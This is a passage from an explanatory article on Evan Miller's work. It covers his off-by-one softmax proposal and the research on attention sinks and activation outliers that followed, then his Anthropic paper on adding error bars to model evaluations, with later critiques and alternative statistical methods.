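| First tokens kept | Ordinary softmax | Miller's softmax | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
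| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The paper describes Miller's version as a slight improvement, but it did worse than ordinary softmax in every row except the last. The model evidently still relied on its first tokens, while the model with a learned sink needed only the sink and the recent tokens. The test was small, with one model of each kind, and it measured performance on long texts, not outliers or compression.

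In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had one, and 91% did even when the input was random tokens. In small models that they trained, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, but did not appear when there was too little training data.

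To test whether softmax was the cause, they replaced it with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, it rose to 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without rescaling reduced the share from 45% to 2.5% but made predictions slightly worse. These results support Miller's view that the fixed sum is at least part of the cause. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers a proof for a class of tasks that depend on a trigger.

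Gu and colleagues also tried something close to Miller's extra token. They gave each head an extra key with a value of zero, but let the model learn the key, so its score could vary with the current token. After this change, no head had a sink on the first token, the model predicted text as well as before, and the extreme activations disappeared.

### Does the change remove outliers?

Kaul and colleagues ran the most direct test of Miller's own formula. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and much higher when a few are extreme. A programmer had earlier tried to train a small GPT with the formula, but focused on the kurtosis of the model's weights and left the activations for later.

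In the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with 130 million parameters, changing the softmax did not harm predictions, and perplexity was 22.7 instead of 22.9. They also tested a second change. Most language models are trained with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the size of each parameter's updates using running averages of its past gradients. Kaul and colleagues suspected that this lets a few parameters grow very large, so they designed OrthoAdam, which computes the averages after mixing the parameters' gradients together. The results for the four combinations were:

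| Softmax | Training algorithm | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Miller's | Adam | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Miller's | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Kaul and colleagues found that Miller's change nearly eliminated the dominance of the first token in attention. Xiao and colleagues found that models with the change still relied on first tokens. These results are hard to reconcile, although Kaul's team measured attention and Xiao's measured the damage from removing tokens. In models trained with Adam, the change did not affect outliers at other positions, so Kaul and colleagues rejected Miller's explanation and called outliers and attention dominance "disjoint phenomena".

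Their own numbers suggest a weaker conclusion. Miller's change alone reduced kurtosis at the first token by two thirds, and OrthoAdam alone left it at 446. Only the two changes together brought kurtosis close to normal everywhere. Miller seems to have identified one of two causes, but he was wrong to expect that removing it would be enough.

The two changes also made compression much easier. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of a model with 1.4 billion parameters in 4 bits, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 without the changes, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with both. Their main compression results don't include a model with Miller's change alone, so those results don't show how much of the benefit comes from it.

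### From a fixed 1 to a learned number

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". This bias allows the head to pay no attention to any token. The card cites Miller's essay and the paper by Xiao and colleagues. The citation shows that OpenAI knew of his essay and saw the resemblance, but it doesn't show that the design came from it.

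With a learned bias s, the formula becomes

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(xⱼ))

If s is 0, this is Miller's version. If s is a large negative number, the result is practically ordinary softmax. Each head learns its own s, which adds only 2,304 numbers to the larger model's 117 billion parameters.

A fixed 1 may not suit every head, partly because heads attend to different lengths of text. The layers of gpt-oss alternate between heads that attend to only 128 tokens and heads that can attend to up to 131,072. If every token has a score of −5, Miller's weights sum to 0.46 over 128 tokens but to 0.999 over 131,072, because the many small terms add up to far more than 1. To keep the total below 1%, a head with the longer view would have to lower all its scores to about −16. With a learned bias s, it can keep them at −5 and raise s to about 11.4. OpenAI doesn't compare the models with and without the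 bias, so its contribution to their performance is unknown.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, object that even a learned s is the same for every input, and point out that it leaves the tokens' relative shares unchanged. Both points follow from rewriting Miller's function as the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials. The total attention does depend on the input, but only through the same scores that divide it among the tokens.

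Gated attention, which Bae and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues, keeps ordinary softmax but multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The model computes this gate from its current representation of the token. A gate near 0 silences the head whatever its scores are. But the softmax weights still sum to one, so they may remain concentrated on a few tokens.

Bae and colleagues at the Korean company NAVER instead multiply the softmax weights by a factor that depends on the input, and add a small amount to every token's weight. In their tests, models with a learned s still concentrated attention on the sink and the first token, while their method reduced the first token's share further. They report more stable training and better results on language tasks than with ordinary softmax or a learned s.

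## Treating model evaluations as experiments: the work at Anthropic

Miller published *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on November 4, 2024. AI researchers at the time usually reported one average score per model and printed the highest in bold, without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller argued that an eval is an experiment and should be analyzed as one. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models did include confidence intervals, but he thought some were too wide and others too narrow.

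His running example is a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads 65.5% to 63.0% on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, while Dreadnought leads on two other evals by slightly more. Someone who only counts wins would choose Dreadnought.

### Questions as a sample

Miller assumes that the questions in an eval are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that whole population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, calls the "question universe". A model's score on question i has two parts:

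sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered the question many times, and εᵢ is the random part, which exists because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The overall score is therefore uncertain because of both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers.

People write eval questions or collect them from exams, then choose which to keep. Hardly anyone draws them at random. A confidence interval on a model's score shows how much the score might vary with a different set of similar questions. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys, questions the model saw in training, or a set of questions that represents a skill badly. Miller addresses only the statistics, not these problems.

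### Standard errors and clusters

His first recommendation is to report a standard error with every score, based on the Central Limit Theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve, even if the individual draws do not. The standard error is √(Var(s)/n), where n is the number of questions. If every answer is simply right or wrong and s̄ is the average score, this becomes

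√(s̄(1 − s̄)/n)

For Galleon's 65.5% on MATH, the result is √(0.655 × 0.345/5,000), or 0.67 percentage points. For Dreadnought it is 0.68.

Meta had used this shortcut for all its evals, including some that give partial credit. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when each one is either 0 or 1, so the shortcut made the confidence intervals for the partial-credit evals too wide. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. Engineers at the job site Indeed (2026) prefer the bootstrap for models whose answers vary, and resample whole inputs. For a plain average over many independent questions, the bootstrap and Miller's method give nearly the same standard error.

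The second recommendation concerns questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed and which Wizard already offered:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

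The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A product is positive when the model does better than its average on both questions, or worse on both. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If the scores are identical within each group, each group counts as a single observation.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's own models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each:

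| Eval | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is about three times larger than one that treats the questions as independent. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions measure a model about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would. Meta's intervals for reading tests did not account for clustering, so Miller judged them too narrow.

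### More answers, same temperature

The third recommendation is to reduce the randomness of the answers. If a model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the results for each question, the variance of the overall score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

where E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer to a given question. Suppose that answers are right or wrong and that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Researchers also shouldn't count repeated answers as separate questions, since they are as closely related as questions about one passage.

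A multiple-choice eval can reach that limit with a single run. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the right answer is "B" and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.7, the researcher can record a score of 0.7, which removes the random part of the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. In November 2024, Anthropic knew of no open-source eval framework that offered this method.

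Another way to make answers less random is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. Miller advises against this unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example of a true/false eval, the probability of a correct answer varies by question and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the researcher gains no precision and can no longer improve the estimate with repeated answers. If the probabilities instead range from 1/3 to 1, the change also raises the average score from 67%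 to 75% without any improvement in the model.

### Comparing two models

The fourth recommendation applies when two models answer the same questions. A simple comparison combines their standard errors as if the scores were independent. For Galleon and Dreadnought on MATH this gives √(0.67² + 0.68²), or 0.96 points. But models tend to find the same questions hard, and the difference between their scores on each question removes that shared difficulty. If r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the average paired difference is

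√(SE²_A + SE²_B − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Miller gives the two fictional models' scores on MATH a correlation of 0.5, which lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.68. Galleon's lead of 2.5 points then has a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Without pairing, the interval would run from 0.6 to 4.4. Galleon would still be ahead, but matching the paired precision would take about twice as many questions.

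On MGSM, Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points. If all 2,500 questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 even without pairing, and the interval from 0.4 to 5.0 would suggest a real lead. Miller instead uses paired differences and groups the ten translations of each question, which gives a standard error of 1.7 and an interval from −0.7 to 6.1, which includes zero. Across the three evals, the only statistically significant lead is Galleon's on MATH.

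Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular evals. When two models have similar standard errors, comparing their scores question by question, or pairing, therefore reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 30% to 70%. Pairing requires no extra eval runs, but it does require each model's score on every question, or at least the correlation between the scores. Miller therefore asks developers to publish correlations and paired differences. CUPED, which he had worked on at Eppo, similarly subtracts variation that an analyst can predict.

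Miller's test concerns only averages, so a significant difference is a limited finding. Oh (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks from public leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one property people commonly assume of a superior model was missing, such as winning on most tasks.

### How many questions an eval needs

The fifth recommendation is to calculate, before running an eval, whether it can detect the difference of interest. The number of questions required is

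n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

The two z values are again 1.96 and 0.84, and δ is the minimum detectable effect. ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' underlying scores on a question, and the other two terms measure the randomness of the models' answers.

In Miller's example, the answers have no random part, ω² is 1/9, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions, and he concludes that new evals should have at least 1,000.

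In the example, Miller mistakenly derives ω² = 1/9 from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. His formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which would require only 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third, which is still within the range Anthropic observed.

His assumption that answers have no random part matters much more. The table applies his formula to the same 3-point difference, with right-or-wrong answers and the spread of difficulty he uses elsewhere in the paper:

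| Correlation of underlying scores | Token probabilities | Four answers per question | One answer per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,454 | 2,181 | 4,361 |
| 1/3 | 969 | 1,696 | 3,876 |
| 1/2 | 727 | 1,454 | 3,634 |

An eval that samples one answer per question would need nearly 4,000 questions, so 1,000 is a minimum under favorable conditions. If the questions are fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. Miller finds that with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to less than 8.

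This is the rule from Miller's 2010 essay on A/B testing, n = 16σ²/δ² in each group, with additional terms. An eval without pairing, with a variance of σ² for each model, has ω² = 2σ² and needs as many questions as the 2010 rule requires in each group, so the top left entry in the table matches the 2010 result, apart from rounding 15.7 up to 16. The newer version subtracts the shared difficulty of the questions and separates out the randomness of the answers, which can be reduced without adding questions.

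The two texts also share a source, *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* by the economists List, Sadoff and Wagner. Miller recommended it as further reading in 2010 and based his derivation on it in 2024. His practical advice changed little. In 2010 he told makers of testing software to show users how large an effect their experiment could detect, and in 2024 he told researchers to calculate this before deciding whether an eval was worth running.

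### Small evals

The best-supported criticism concerns evals with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that evals need error bars but object to basing them on the Central Limit Theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. With 19 out of 20, the 95% interval extends to 104.6%.

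Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the intervals fail by simulating thousands of evals in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller evals. Clustered, paired and bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time when there were few questions.

For a single model and independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Miller had used this interval, which suits small samples, to rank items by their ratings in 2009, but he did not include it in the evals paper.

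For clustered and paired questions, the researchers recommend Bayesian methods, but their main simulations gave these methods an advantage. The simulated accuracies came from the same distributions that the Bayesian methods assumed, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. When the researchers changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as Miller's.

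Miller partly anticipates the criticism. He restricts the theorem to evals with "a large number of questions", though he doesn't say how many that is. His power formula also shows that an eval with 100 questions can only detect differences of about 9 points, even in his favorable example. But a power calculation doesn't correct an interval that is too narrow, and many demanding evals are small. Bowyer and colleagues list one with 75 machine learning competitions and another with 15 mathematics problems.

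Clustered standard errors have a similar weakness when there are few groups, even if there are many questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals calculated by resampling whole templates, a method closely related to Miller's clustered formula, contained the true score only 85% of the time. On a coding eval with 40 tasks from two software projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

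Qiu instead estimated ρ, the correlation within groups, from other data. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the ordinary interval must be 2.8 times wider. This correction brought coverage to at least 93% when the score was the average share of correct answers. Miller includes a formula for planning clustered evals but does not test its predictions against real results. Qiu's tests support the general approach, provided the calculation also accounts for how the questions were chosen from a limited supply.

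### Models of the whole data set

Other statisticians would replace the average score with a statistical model of every answer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Miller's standard error is too large for the first, because the questions are fixed and only the answers vary. NIST confirms that it is valid for the second, which Miller set out to measure.

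NIST's alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. On data from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It can also identify suspicious questions, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

*HiBayES*, a method from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), extends this idea to several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. AISI objects to simple tests on averaged data because they ignore this structure. Miller's clustered formula accounts for one level of grouping, which is enough for the average score on a reading test. But it doesn't produce estimates for many subjects at once, and it performs badly when there are few tasks. AISI notes that small samples are often unavoidable because a single task for an AI agent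 can cost hundreds of dollars. When AISI compared two models across several subjects, however, conventional tests and HiBayES found similar differences.

Kuhn (2025) discussed Miller's paper in a talk and then presented a model for graded outcomes such as "incorrect" and "partially correct". Averaging these outcomes requires assigning them numbers, for example by counting a partially correct answer as half, while Kuhn's model uses only their order.

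Miller's formulas still work for a large eval with a simple average, and they have the advantage that readers can check them with a calculator.

### Error bars in practice

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score. According to the 2026 essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies very often draw bars in their charts that extend one standard error in each direction. Readers easily assume that two models differ if their bars don't overlap. If two scores are independent and have equal standard errors, the bars stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 1.41 times the standard error of their difference. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. With paired scores and a correlation of 0.5, the figure is just under 5%, so the bars can be misleading or roughly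 right depending on the correlation, which the chart doesn't show. This objection applies more to the charts than to Miller's paper, which gives the formula for a 95% interval and recommends a separate table of paired differences with their intervals.

Uptake of Miller's recommendations has been uneven. Inspect, AISI's open-source eval framework, already calculated the basic standard error correctly when Miller wrote, and it can average repeated answers by question as he recommends. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that draft NIST guidance tells evaluators to use confidence intervals or standard errors. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still describes the absence of any measure of uncertainty as part of the "status quo". It also warns against applying statistics directly to scores from another language model. Miller's formulas take the scores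 as given, so a grader that consistently favors one model would bias the result without widening the confidence interval.

In February 2025, Miller presented the paper to the data science team at the marketing software company Klaviyo, which released the seminar and an interview as episode 56 of its podcast. The topics Klaviyo lists include why the Central Limit Theorem still matters for the most advanced AI models, how measurement error and clustering complicate its assumptions, and when to calculate a sample size. Klaviyo introduces Miller as a research scientist at Anthropic and the author of the "celebrated A/B testing posts".

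None of the titles on Miller's homepage is about AI safety or risk. But the list seems to end in 2024, the last year in the page's copyright notice, so it doesn't show what he has worked on or said since.
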